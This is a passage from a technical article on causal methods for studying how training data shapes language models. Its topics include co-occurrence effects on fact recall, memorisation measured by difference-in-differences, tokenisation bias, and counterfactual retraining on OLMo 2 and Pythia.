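| BERT-large | 19.81 | 9.27 | 4.14 |
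| MultiBERTs (mean ± standard deviation) | 17.83 ± 0.58 | 9.12 ± 1.16 | 3.73 ± 1.18 |
| ALBERT-base | 14.51 | 3.10 | 5.38 |
| ALBERT-large | 13.95 | 8.15 | 6.32 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 15.18 | 6.69 | 4.24 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 16.52 | 6.47 | 4.89 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.83 | 16.62 | 5.39 |

(The paper's running text swaps the pattern-object and exact-match figures for the MultiBERTs.)

The paper takes BERT-base's subject-object figure to mean that 18.54% of the model's predictions are based on the top companion. That is too literal, because the figure is a difference between two rates. A model that named the top companion on 40% of prompts and the runner-up on 21% would score about the same as one that named them on 19% and 0%.

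In RoBERTa, the two co-occurrence effects are reversed. RoBERTa's developers hadn't released its training data, so Elazar's team trained their own version on the texts used for BERT, which were Wikipedia and a collection of books. Since the counts were the same, the difference must come from the architecture or the training procedure. The team suggests that the reason may be that BERT and ALBERT also learn to judge whether two passages belong together, while RoBERTa doesn't. But they trained only one RoBERTa, so the reversal could also be a fluke of that run, although the MultiBERTs differed very little from one another.

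The team applied the method to 84 saved checkpoints of this RoBERTa, including its random starting weights. The two co-occurrence effects settled after about 20 passes through the data. The exact-match effect stayed around zero for the first 30 passes, then rose slowly to 5.39 points by the end. This is consistent with the model starting to memorise sentences after seeing them many times.

The effects vary widely between relations, which the averages don't show. In the MultiBERTs, the subject-object effect was 57.73 points for manufacturers, 57.64 for capitals and 50.78 for continents, but only 1.96 for fields of work, 1.93 for place of birth (the relation in the Obama example) and 0.01 for occupations. The pattern-object effect ranged from 0.00 for "part of" to 50.34 for "member of", and the exact-match effect from slightly below zero to 42.00 for religion. With differences this large, a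 small average could conceal a strong effect in a few relations. This weakens the paper's suggestion that researchers can delete an arrow from the graph when the average effect is near zero.

As a control, the team ran the same analysis on models with random weights, which had learned nothing from the corpus. Their subject-object effects were all within half a point of zero. Their pattern-object effects ranged from −3.52 to 3.58 points, so ALBERT-base's 3.10 could be noise.

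### Does the adjustment remove the confounding?

The random-weight control shows that the method doesn't produce a subject-object effect when the model has learned nothing. The control can't rule out confounding, because an untrained model hasn't learned from the suspected confounders either.

One of these is whether the object is the correct answer. The correct object tends to be the one that appears most often with the subject, and a model may name it because some sentence stated the fact. According to the graph, holding the subject-object count fixed would solve this problem, but the team held it fixed only within broad bins. "Paris" shares 31,535 sentences with "France" and 3,042 with "Germany", and both counts fall in the highest bin. France is the correct answer, appears with Paris more often than any other object does, and shares about ten times as many sentences with it as Germany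 does, so this comparison cannot separate the three explanations. The effect is also largest for relations such as capitals and manufacturers, where the correct answer is probably usually the object that appears most often with the subject.

Anti-patterns help with this, but they have their own problems. A model that answers "France" to "Paris is not the capital of" may have learned the fact but failed to process the word "not". One anti-pattern for musical genres is "[X] invented [Y] music". If the subject is a jazz musician who invented no genre, "jazz" is still the best available guess, and the model cannot decline to answer.

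Elazar and colleagues also scored a hypothetical model that always answers correctly. Its subject-object effect was only 0.23 points, which suggests that correct answers don't inflate the estimates. They attribute the low score to the design of the experiment, but such a low score is hard to reconcile with their scoring rule, under which the correct answer "Apple" counts towards the effect for Safari. The paper's sample rows are also inconsistent. "France" does not count as a match for "Paris, the capital of", although it is both the model's answer and the top companion. It is therefore unclear how much of the 18.54 points comes from correct answers.

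Names are another possible confounder. Someone with an Italian name is likely to appear in text alongside Italian places, and a model can also guess Italy from what it has learned about other people with Italian names. Matching on the subject doesn't remove this confounder, because the name still makes one object a more likely guess than the other. When a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may be recalling the fact or only guessing from a Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) separated these cases in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* and found that middle layers mattered most for exact recall, while later layers were critical for guesses and heuristics.

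The object's overall frequency in the corpus also matters, because a common name such as London is likely both to appear alongside the subject and to be the model's default answer. The formula for subject-object co-occurrence doesn't include this frequency.

Elazar and colleagues call unobserved confounding the "Achilles heel" of most non-experimental studies, including their own, and describe the assumption that they have observed every confounder as strong and untestable. They also leave their hand-drawn graph open to revision. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues knew their main confounder because it was the automaton they used to generate the strings, but nobody has a complete list of confounders for Wikipedia.

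### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Researchers who cannot rule out a hidden confounder can still calculate how strong it would have to be to explain a result. This is called sensitivity analysis, and Elazar's team traces it to a 1959 paper on smoking and lung cancer by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues. In the simplest version, the hidden variable is either present or absent and has the same effect on every case:

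bias = (effect of the hidden variable on the outcome) × (how much more common it is among treated cases)

In the invented example, a hidden property could explain all the remaining 10 points if it made the model 25 points more likely to name an object and was 40 percentage points more common among top companions than among other objects in the same row. To explain BERT-base's 18.54 points, a property that raised the chance of naming an object by 50 points would have to be 37 percentage points more common among top companions than among comparable runners-up. Being the correct answer could plausibly meet both conditions on ordinary prompts, but probably not on most anti-patterns.

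*Sense and Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) offers a more flexible method, which assumes a simple form only for the hidden confounder's influence and lets researchers use any model for the observed data. They can then calculate which confounders would produce a bias as large as the estimated effect, and judge whether any are realistic. Elazar's team left such an analysis to future work, and later studies of the same kind of facts have mostly reported correlations or retrained models instead.

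### Comparing facts inside one model

Even without hidden confounders, the estimates may not predict what would happen if someone changed the corpus. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal quantity as the average difference in outcome between two training recipes, one with a change and one without it, where a recipe is everything that goes into a training run. For Obama and Chicago, the change would be an edit to the training texts. Elazar's team never observed the outcome of such an edit. They compared objects that are top companions with objects that aren't, inside models trained on the original texts. The 25 MultiBERTs make the estimate more reliable across seeds, but they all learned from the same corpus, so they add no information about what a different corpus would do.

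The edit is also ambiguous. In the team's example, Washington replaces Chicago as the place that appears most often with Obama. The formula requires Chicago's count to stay the same, so the edit has to add sentences about Obama and Washington. A model might learn from what these sentences state as well as from how many there are.

The added sentences would also affect other cases. König and colleagues call this interference and consider it a major weakness of studies that treat parts of one training run as separate units. It is unavoidable here because a subject normally has only one top companion. Moving Washington into first place displaces Chicago, so treating one case changes the treatment of its matched control. Edits about one person may also change answers about another, as with Barack and Michelle Obama. Comparing facts within one model also cannot detect an effect the corpus has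 on all of them equally.

Co-occurrence may still have a real effect despite these objections. The study makes such an effect more plausible than a raw correlation would, because it compares two objects for the same subject and prompt. Its anti-patterns could provide stronger evidence, but the paper reports only averages that combine them with true prompts. The estimates depend on too many assumptions to be used as predictions of how many points accuracy or error would change after an edit.

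### Other models and other tests

Kang and Choi (2023) extended the question to generative models in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, but without the causal adjustment. They tested four models, the largest of them GPT-J, and counted how often subjects and objects appeared in the same document of the Pile. In 38% of its errors, GPT-J chose a word that appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did. For example, it gave Tim Mitchell's birthplace as London (246 shared documents) instead of Detroit (19).

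The figure was 95% for facts whose subject and correct answer never appeared together, and 0% for facts whose correct answer appeared with the subject more often than any other answer. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since no wrong answer can have a higher count than the top one, and almost any plausible wrong answer will have a count above zero. The London example could also reflect how often the city is mentioned overall.

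Kang and Choi also tried answering the questions with counts alone. For each question, they took the correct answers to other questions about the same relation and chose the one that appeared most often with the subject. This method was right about 60% of the time, and GPT-J did no better. The result makes the near-zero score of the hypothetical perfect model in the earlier study more puzzling, although the two studies used different corpora and counting methods.

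Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, avoided the problem of hidden confounders by intervening on the prompt. They took Wikipedia sentences with a missing word, hid some of the remaining words, and measured how far the model's score fell. The score is 1 divided by the rank the model gives the correct answer. For a version of BERT-base, hiding the words nearest the gap lowered the score by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.18 for the words that co-occur most strongly with the answer, 0.16 for the words that determine the fact, and 0.11 for random words.

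Because the researchers changed the prompts, the drops are causal effects of words in the prompt, not of counts in the training texts. The groups of words can also overlap. In the paper's example about the date of Columbus's death, "Columbus" helps determine the fact and is also among the words that co-occur most strongly with the answer.

Two retraining studies support the direction of the original result. When Nadkarni and colleagues removed co-occurrences from part of OLMo 2's training data, accuracy on the affected facts fell but stayed at least 30 points above a baseline that always names a relation's most common object. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that deleting every Persian sentence containing both the subject and the object of a fact lowered a model's accuracy in Persian from 46.6% to 40.0%. Deleting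 every sentence that mentioned the subject lowered it to 32.4%.

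## Natural experiments inside a single training run

Elazar and colleagues had to adjust for confounders because the counts in their corpus were not randomly assigned. Some features of a training run are random, however. The training software shuffles the texts, so chance determines whether a model sees a document near the start or near the end, and developers usually hold a few texts back altogether. Other features depend on an arbitrary threshold, such as the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Economists call situations like these natural experiments, because chance or an arbitrary rule determines the treatment instead of an experimenter. Two of their methods, difference-in-differences and regression discontinuity, can estimate causal effects from a single training run.

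### Memorisation as a causal effect

A common test of whether a model has memorised a text is to give it the first 32 tokens and check whether it continues with exactly the next 32. But a model can also pass because the text is easy to predict, like a list of consecutive numbers. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, instead define memorisation as the difference that training on a text makes to how well the model predicts it. Let Y_c(x; g) be the log-probability that the model gives text x at checkpoint c if it trained on x at step g, and Y_c(x; ∞) the log-probability at the same checkpoint if it never trained on x. Then

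counterfactual memorisation of x = Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞)

The 32-token test leaves out the second term, so it assumes that the model could not have continued the text without training on it. That is reasonable for long, unusual passages but not for all passages. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied passages that Pythia models could recite by the end of training, including some with at most five copies in the training data. After only 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, the 1-billion-parameter model already predicted these rare passages better than other rare ones. Hardly any of them can have appeared in training by then, so this advantage must come mostly from something else, such as simpler wording or similar passages elsewhere in the data.

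Nobody can observe the second term for a text the model trained on, so Lesci and colleagues estimate an average over all texts the model saw at the same step, using held-out texts for comparison.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a model trains on a batch of texts at some step, and researchers score both this batch and a held-out set just before that step and at a later checkpoint. These are invented averages, in nats:

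| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained batch | −100 | −90 | +10 |
| Held-out texts | −101 | −95 | +6 |

Comparing the two groups afterwards gives a difference of 5 nats. But the batch was already 1 nat easier before the model trained on it. The held-out texts improved by 6 nats because the model was learning from other text in the meantime, and the batch would presumably have improved by about as much anyway. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

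effect = [Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_{g−1}(g)] − [Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_{g−1}(∞)] = 10 − 6 = 4 nats

Here Ȳ is a group's average score, g marks the trained batch, and ∞ marks the held-out texts. An effect of 4 nats multiplies the probability of a whole text by about 55, and one of 5 nats would multiply it by about 148.

The formula follows from two assumptions:

- **No anticipation:** training on a batch has no effect before it happens. The batch's earlier score of −100 is therefore the score it would have had if the model were never going to train on it.
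- **Parallel trends:** without training on the batch, its average score would have changed by as much as that of the held-out texts. It would have risen by 6 nats, to −94.

The missing counterfactual is therefore −94, and the effect is −90 − (−94) = 4 nats.

The no-anticipation assumption holds almost automatically in a training run, because the weights at one step cannot depend on a later batch. In economics it can easily fail, for example if firms lay off workers before a minimum wage rises. Duplicates are a bigger problem in training runs, because if the model has already seen a copy of a text, the "before" score includes that copy's effect. Lesci and colleagues therefore used Pythia models trained on a version of the Pile from which the developers had removed near-duplicate documents.

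If the trained and held-out texts are random samples from the same source, the parallel trends assumption holds, and the simple comparison is also correct on average. Difference-in-differences still works if the held-out texts are harder by a constant amount, which could happen if developers remove duplicates only from the training set. It fails if the model is improving faster on one group for reasons other than training on those texts. For instance, a held-out set with an unusual amount of code would be a poor comparison while the model is rapidly getting better at code.

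Difference-in-differences can also be more precise than the simple comparison, because each text serves as its own baseline. If all scores have variance σ², a group of n texts adds σ²/n to the variance of the simple comparison and 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n to that of difference-in-differences, where ρ is the correlation between a text's scores before and after. Difference-in-differences is therefore more precise when ρ is above 0.5. When ρ is 0.95, its variance is a tenth of the simple comparison's.

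### Memorisation in the Pythia models

The Pythia models suit this method because they all trained on the same data in the same order, and their developers released a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Lesci and colleagues studied models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They sampled 100 training sequences of 2,049 tokens from each interval between checkpoints, 14,300 in all, and another 2,000 from the held-out set. They scored all 16,300 sequences at 96 points in training, from the random starting weights to the end of the first pass through the data.

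The immediate effect of training on a sequence was strongest early in the run. It followed the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights and in these models rises briefly, then declines. Much of the effect then faded, levelling off about 25,000 steps after the model saw the sequence. At the end of the first pass, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero for many groups of sequences, and it was largest for those the model had seen last. The team suggests that the large steps early in training imprint new text more strongly, but also overwrite more of the older text, than the small steps later on.

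Larger models memorised more and forgot less, and the smallest model retained nothing measurable. The pattern over time was similar enough across sizes that results from the 410-million-parameter model predicted those of the 12-billion-parameter one. Developers who want to train on a text without the model memorising it should put it early in the run.

The paper's abstract goes further, stating that data order and learning rate determine memorisation. The design does not isolate the learning rate, because a sequence's position also determines how capable the model is when it sees the sequence and how much training follows. Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of a sequence at each position, but it doesn't show why the effect varies between positions. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models absorb most when training is about 10–20% complete, and suggest that spare capacity,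 language ability and competition from other data all matter. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train models with different learning-rate schedules.

The recency effect contradicted an earlier result. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the models, predicted that the models would memorise later data more, but found that the sequences they could complete word for word were spread evenly through the run. Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different measures and statistics. Exact completion is a coarse measure because a passage can become much more probable without becoming the model's top choice. Another coarse measure, the share of tokens predicted correctly, mostly did not show the immediate effect in their own data for the 410-million-parameter model.

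Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found the same recency effect with a simpler natural experiment. They scored passages from the training data with a trained model and correlated the scores with the passages' positions in training. Since the order was random, differences in content can't produce a systematic correlation. The correlations were small, between 0.001 and 0.1, but with up to a million passages they were clearly not zero. A Pythia model trained on the data in a different order showed almost no correlation. The team wanted to let developers prove that someone else's model derives from theirs. The trace of the order lasts long enough for this, since in one OLMo model it was still detectable after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens.

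The same test uncovered an apparent labelling error. One Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters is documented as having been trained on the deduplicated Pile, but its scores matched the order of the original Pile. Lesci and colleagues had already excluded the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints did not seem to match the published data order. Such natural experiments depend on accurate records of which data the model saw and when.

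An average over a group can also hide different kinds of forgetting. Eichin and colleagues simulated a training update at each checkpoint and split its effect on a passage into contributions from the passage itself and from other text. The other text tended to undo what the model had learned for memorised passages with more than five copies in the data, but made little difference on average for those with fewer copies. This might explain why some passages need repetition and others don't, but the evidence comes from simulated updates and only 32 passages of each kind.

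### One model or an architecture

An estimate such as the 4 nats in the example describes one particular model. Lesci and colleagues hold ξ, the run's starting weights and data order, fixed and average over the texts in a batch. Feldman and Zhang had done the opposite in 2020. They trained many models on different subsets of a dataset and, for each example, compared the models that had seen it with those that hadn't. That holds the example fixed and averages over runs:

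architectural memorisation of x = E_ψ[Y_T(x; G(x)) − Y_T(x; ∞)]

Here ψ stands for the randomness that differs between runs, T is the last training step, and G(x) is the step at which the shuffle placed x. Lesci and colleagues call this architectural memorisation because it describes what a type of model tends to do.

The two quantities can be very different. Suppose a text gains 8 nats if it falls in the last tenth of training and nothing otherwise. Its architectural memorisation is the average, 0.8 nats, although no individual model shows an effect of that size. A novelist who wants to know whether a released model has memorised a book needs the figure for that model, while a developer choosing between two architectures would learn more from the average.

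Averaging over data orders also hides the influence of timing, though researchers can avoid this by fixing a batch's position. *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (2025) defines the memorisation of a batch at a given position by keeping the batch there, shuffling all the others many times, and averaging the final results. Since that many training runs would take a lot of compute, the paper estimates the results from the checkpoints of a single run.

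None of these averages gives the effect of one text on one model. Influence functions are designed to estimate that effect, but their assumptions don't hold for large language models.

### A cutoff in the vocabulary

The second natural experiment concerns how training software divides text into tokens. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text into a new token. Developers set the vocabulary size in advance. If it is 32,000, the 32,000th candidate gets its own token and the 32,001st does not, although the two are about equally common. A model might receive "hello" as one token if the word makes the cutoff, and as "he" followed by "llo" if it doesn't.

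Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, used this cutoff to estimate how much having its own token raises the probability that a model gives to a string of characters. Comparing all the strings inside the vocabulary with all those outside would be misleading, because the ones inside are more common. Regression discontinuity compares only cases close to the cutoff, much as one might compare students who narrowly won a scholarship with students who narrowly missed it. The team fitted this equation to strings in a window of 5,000 around the cutoff:

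log-probability = α + β × (rank / 1,000) + ψ × (1 if in the vocabulary, 0 if not) + error

The β term captures any gradual change with rank, and ψ is the size of the jump at the cutoff. This jump is a causal effect if the average log-probability of strings would vary smoothly with rank at the cutoff, both if all of them had their own token and if none did. This assumption is plausible because developers fix the vocabulary size beforehand, without looking at how well a model predicts particular strings.

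The method requires a ranking of the tokens that missed the cutoff, and developers rarely publish one. The team therefore built a ranked list of 320,000 tokens, cut it off at different points, and trained its own models. It also left out strings that are part of longer tokens in the vocabulary, because adding "hello" to the vocabulary, for example, changes how often the model sees "he".

Any jump reflects imperfect learning, because a perfect model would show none. If the true probability of "hello" in some context is 0.001, a perfect model with a token for "hello" gives that token a probability of 0.001. A perfect model without one might give "he" a probability of 0.02 and then "llo" a probability of 0.05, which multiply to 0.001. Lesci and colleagues prove that this holds for any tokeniser, because each string has exactly one standard division into tokens, so a model that matches the true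 distribution over token sequences gives every string its true probability.

If an untrained model gives all 32,000 tokens equal probability, a two-token string is 32,000 times less probable than a one-token string, a difference of about 10.4 nats. In a model with 57 million parameters, the effect of a string having its own token dropped sharply over the first 2,000 steps, then slowly grew. By the end of training, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, and those just outside had −10.60. The difference of 2.88 nats means that a string was more than 17 times as probable if it had its own token.

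With WordPiece, a method that favours pairs whose parts rarely occur separately, the effect was 2.51 nats. It was weaker with a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, possibly because strings near that cutoff are more common and the model trains on them more often. In models with 340 million and 850 million parameters, the effect was around 1 nat, a factor of about 2.7, and it did not seem to shrink with further training. All of these models are small, so the result doesn't establish how large the effect is in today's leading models.

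The texts have the same content on both sides of the cutoff, so this effect comes from how the tokeniser encodes them. That matters for studies that explain behaviour by counting words, because common names are more likely to have their own tokens, and part of their advantage in a model's answers could come from the tokeniser. But the estimate applies directly only to strings near the cutoff. Because the fitted lines are almost flat, Lesci and colleagues suggest that the estimate extends further, but a flat line across a few thousand uncommon strings is weak evidence about the most common words. They also used the same seed throughout, so their standard errors leave out variation between runs.

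### Training dates as a cutoff

Another possible cutoff is the date when developers stop collecting training data. *SoK* (2024) compared research papers from February 2023, the last month before one such date, with papers from March 2023. Attempts to tell the two groups apart scored 0.534 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the papers had barely changed. The design only works if researchers know the exact date and have enough texts close to it. Even then, the two groups can overlap, as when a March paper shares material with a February one.

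Whether accuracy drops after a model's training cutoff can also depend on how researchers test it. If models do worse on questions about material published after their cutoff, researchers often conclude that the models had memorised the older material. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had an AI model write 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers, and tested eight models on questions from before and after each model's cutoff. On average, accuracy was 2.19 percentage points higher after the cutoff. But when they blanked out words in the abstracts of 400 of the papers and asked three models to fill them in, accuracy was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cutoff.

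A model may therefore have trained on the papers even if it shows no drop on rewritten questions. Training on a paper is unlikely to make questions about it harder, so the increase probably means that the later questions were easier for some other reason. The same drift in difficulty could distort any comparison that covers many months on each side of the cutoff.

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of mismatch can mislead. The researchers trained a small Pythia model further on half of a set of White House press statement titles from the Biden administration, then used the model's loss to guess which titles it had trained on. The guesses scored above 0.95 on the scale from 0.5 to 1 when the comparison titles came from the second Trump administration, but only about 0.6 when they came from the other half of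 the Biden set. Most of the apparent memorisation was therefore a difference in language between the administrations.

Even and colleagues corrected the first comparison by giving more weight to Trump-era titles that resembled the training titles, which lowered the score to about 0.6. The same correction removed most of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model's apparent memorisation of scientific preprints, GitHub code and biomedical articles. The correction works only if some of the outside texts resemble the training texts closely enough to stand in for them.

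### Effects that a single run cannot isolate

A perfect comparison group doesn't remove interference within a single run, because every text changes the weights that determine all the scores. Even and colleagues prove that when a run includes texts at random, a simple comparison still approaches the right answer as the number of texts grows, as long as no single text changes the model's behaviour much. Theory doesn't guarantee this for large neural networks in general.

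Interference also limits what difference-in-differences can measure. If training on a batch of French text improves a model's French in general, the model also does better on held-out French texts, and the method subtracts that improvement. The estimate then includes only what the model learned about the particular texts in the batch, which may be a small part of what it learned from them.

The method is also hard to apply to facts that appear throughout the corpus. It could estimate how much one article about Obama's career in Chicago raised the probability of that article's wording. To find out whether such articles make the model name Chicago as his birthplace, a researcher would need to score the model before it had seen any of them. Removing duplicate documents doesn't help, because thousands of different documents connect Obama with Chicago.

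The main limitation of these experiments is that researchers can study only what the run happened to vary. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) used the Pile's random split into training and test sets to study the effect of giving Wikipedia extra weight in training. The difference in memorisation was small compared with the variation across datasets. But on its own, such a split compares documents that got the extra weight with documents the model never saw, so it can't separate the effect of the weight from the effect of including the documents at all.

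Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, raises the same problem. Questions that leaked into a corpus may differ from those that didn't in difficulty, format or popularity, and an existing run rarely shows how the model would have scored on the leaked questions had they not leaked. *LeakScale* (2026) therefore controls which test questions enter the training data and measures how the model's score changes.

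## Editing documents and retraining

To find out how a model would have behaved without the sentences that link Obama to Chicago, researchers have to edit the corpus and train on it again. This method, called counterfactual retraining, changes only the training data. Kandpal and colleagues used it when they deleted documents about trivia questions, but they had to train a second model from scratch. Nadkarni and colleagues instead repeated short stretches of training, which takes so little compute that researchers can test many different edits.

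### Repeating a stretch of training

The method requires the training texts in their original order, a checkpoint to restart from, and the optimiser state, which includes running averages of recent gradients that the training software uses to compute the next step. Without this state, a restarted run will drift away from the original even on identical data. The OLMo 2 models come with all three, and Nadkarni's team used the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions.

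The researchers first chose test questions on which the model's behaviour had changed. For facts, these were questions that the model got wrong at every earlier checkpoint, then consistently got right until a fixed later point in training, which makes lucky guesses less likely. Suppose the 1-billion-parameter model first named Paris as the capital of France at step 2,000. The researchers would search the text from steps 1,500 to 2,000 for documents containing both "Paris" and "France", and replace them with unrelated documents from the next stretch of training. They would then return to step 1,500, restore the optimiser state and learning rate, and retrain to step 2,000 with everything else in its original order. In over 96% of the swaps, the new document had exactly as many tokens as the old one, so the surrounding text stayed in place.

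The effect of the edit is a difference between two repeated runs:

effect = accuracy after repeating the stretch on edited text − accuracy after repeating it on the original text

The stretch on the original text has to be repeated, even though the original checkpoint already exists, because repeating a training run can give a different result. A computer can in principle repeat a run exactly, but Nadkarni and colleagues got different results each time they repeated the same steps on the same data, which they attribute to noise from spreading the work across many processors. They therefore ran each condition three or five times and averaged the results.

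The choice of questions turns this noise into bias. The model had answered all the chosen questions correctly, so its score on them started at 100% and noise could only lower it. On 77 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.8% after training on the unchanged text again. In a comparison with the original checkpoint, those 15 lost points would have looked like an effect of the edit. On questions the model had not yet learned, noise could only raise the score, because it had got all of them wrong. After a repeat on unchanged text, it got 13.6% of the MMLU ones right.

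### Removing the documents that mention a fact

The first experiments used facts about 12 relations, such as citizenship and capital cities. Between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents mentioned both the subject and the object of a chosen fact, depending on the model and the stretch of training. Replacing those documents lowered accuracy in every case, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always names the relation's most common object.

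The researchers then replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object, which was 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents. This suppressed learning completely. They also took facts that the model would learn in the next stretch and moved the relevant documents earlier in training. Accuracy on these facts rose well above the baseline but did not reach 100%.

Co-occurrences in the preceding stretch are therefore only a partial cause of learning, because removing them didn't bring accuracy down to the baseline. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the remaining accuracy could come from co-occurrences earlier in training, from chains of documents that connect the two names indirectly, or from text about similar entities. They count something as a cause if changing it changes the model's behaviour, so a partial cause qualifies.

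A partial drop in average accuracy may also mean that the documents were essential for some facts and unnecessary for others. If a model needs five articles to learn a country's capital and has seen ten, removing any five changes nothing, although all ten contributed. A small effect from removing documents therefore doesn't prove that the model learned little from them.

The larger edit is harder to interpret because it changed 28% to 53% of all tokens. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, which suggests that the edit did not simply damage the model. But those facts are an imperfect comparison, because the model had known some of them for longer and didn't know others at all. It had only just learned the chosen facts, and the repeated runs show that it could easily lose them.

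A further experiment gives better evidence that specific documents mattered. The researchers replaced the co-occurrence documents with others that expressed the same kind of relation between different names, such as another country and its capital. This had about the same effect as replacing them with unrelated documents, so the effect came from removing the particular pair of names rather than the general topic.

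Matching documents by the names they contain is also imprecise. The team asked GPT-5 to judge samples of matched documents, and it rated between 9.8% and 61.3% of them as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the set of questions and the search method. All of these runs also ended within the first few thousand steps of training. They show whether an edit delays learning a fact, but a model that hasn't learned a fact by step 2,000 may well learn it later.

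### Searching for documents when there are no names to match

Many exam questions don't concern a pair of names. For three multiple-choice tests, Nadkarni and colleagues used search methods to find relevant documents, with the question and its correct answer as the query. BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the query, and DPR compares numerical representations of their meaning. For each question, the team replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents with low-scoring ones from the next stretch. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

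| Test and model | Original text again | BM25 documents replaced | DPR documents replaced | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1B | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.9 |
| MMLU, 7B | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 26.9 |
| OpenBookQA, 1B | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| OpenBookQA, 7B | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 27.6 |
| SciQ, 1B | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 25.0 |
| SciQ, 7B | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 |

Accuracy fell in every case and never reached the baseline. BM25 had the larger effect throughout, which suggests it is better at finding the documents a model learns from, but it also tended to pick longer documents. For MMLU and the smaller model, BM25 replaced 10.2% of the documents and 17.9% of the tokens, while DPR replaced 11.1% of the documents and 10.9% of the tokens. The replacements were also the documents least like the questions, so the model probably lost textbook-like writing in general as well as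 the answers. The 38-point drop for MMLU and the larger model may combine both effects.

### Swapping pronouns

An experimenter can also leave a document in place and change a few words in it. *Pythia* did this in 2023 to study gender bias. It took four models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and repeated the last 7% of their training (21 billion tokens) from a checkpoint, keeping the same text in the same order but changing masculine pronouns to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it also repeated the last 21%.

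The researchers tested the models on WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." All the edited models favoured the stereotyped pronoun less often than the originals did, and the largest went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Bias also fell on a second test, CrowS-Pairs, especially in the larger models. But scores on that test fluctuated during training, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models' bias was changing or the test was unreliable.

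Because this edit affected pronouns throughout the text, the models may have become more likely to use "she" whatever the profession. Nadkarni and colleagues made a more targeted edit. They chose sentence pairs where OLMo 2 identified the right person when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and the wrong person when it didn't. They then changed pronouns only in documents that mentioned the professions in those pairs, from masculine to feminine for jobs held mostly by men and the reverse for jobs held mostly by women.

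Both edits reduced the bias in both models. A general preference for one pronoun can't easily explain this, because the question supplies the pronoun and the model chooses the profession. The samples were small, with 29 and 18 sentence pairs for the larger model. The software also changed pronouns that referred to other people in the same document, so the experiment doesn't show that sentences about, say, female developers caused the reduction.

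### Setting a word's frequency

*Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (Wei, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) controls how often verb forms appear in the training data to study how behaviour changes as a count rises. It tests whether BERT chooses the right form of a verb, such as "adds" rather than "add" after "the section". When trained on ordinary text, BERT made more mistakes with rare verb forms, and also when the competing form was much more common. For example, "combat" appears 102 times as often as "combats" in the paper's corpus, partly because it is also a noun. The two explanations are hard to separate by counting, because a form that is common overall is usually also more common than its competitor.

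The team removed every sentence containing any of 60 verbs, put back a chosen number of those sentences, and trained a new model for each setting. In one series, the singular and plural forms of each verb were equally common, with counts ranging from 1 to 10,000. Errors fell steadily as the counts rose. In another series, the team fixed the count of one form at 100 or 1,000 and varied the count of the other. Errors on the first form increased as the other form became more common, so both absolute and relative frequency affected errors.

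Wei and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict a verb's number, singular or plural, from BERT's internal representations. The classifiers often failed on rare verbs, which accounts for much of the effect of absolute frequency. The frequency of the competing form made no clear difference to their accuracy. When the competing form was more common, BERT seems to have encoded the verb's number but still favoured the more common form.

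This design changes very little apart from the number of examples per verb form. The size of the training set varied by less than 1%, and the models' general accuracy at filling in missing words was 59.96% with 10,000 examples per verb form and 59.91% with one.

### Adding invented facts

Evidence for a real fact is often scattered across a corpus, so it is difficult to remove all of it. Researchers avoid this by inventing facts and adding them. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used passages written by GPT-4 about fictional entities, including a government of Mars. They resumed training OLMo from several checkpoints and replaced some of the original text in the training batches with these passages. In one condition, the model saw the same passage ten times, 100 steps apart. In another, it saw a different paraphrase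 each time, and in a third, it saw the passage only once.

The team tracked the log-probability of key phrases, written ℓ here, and calculated how much of the gain from training the model kept:

share kept after t steps = (ℓ at t steps after the peak − ℓ before training) / (ℓ at the peak − ℓ before training)

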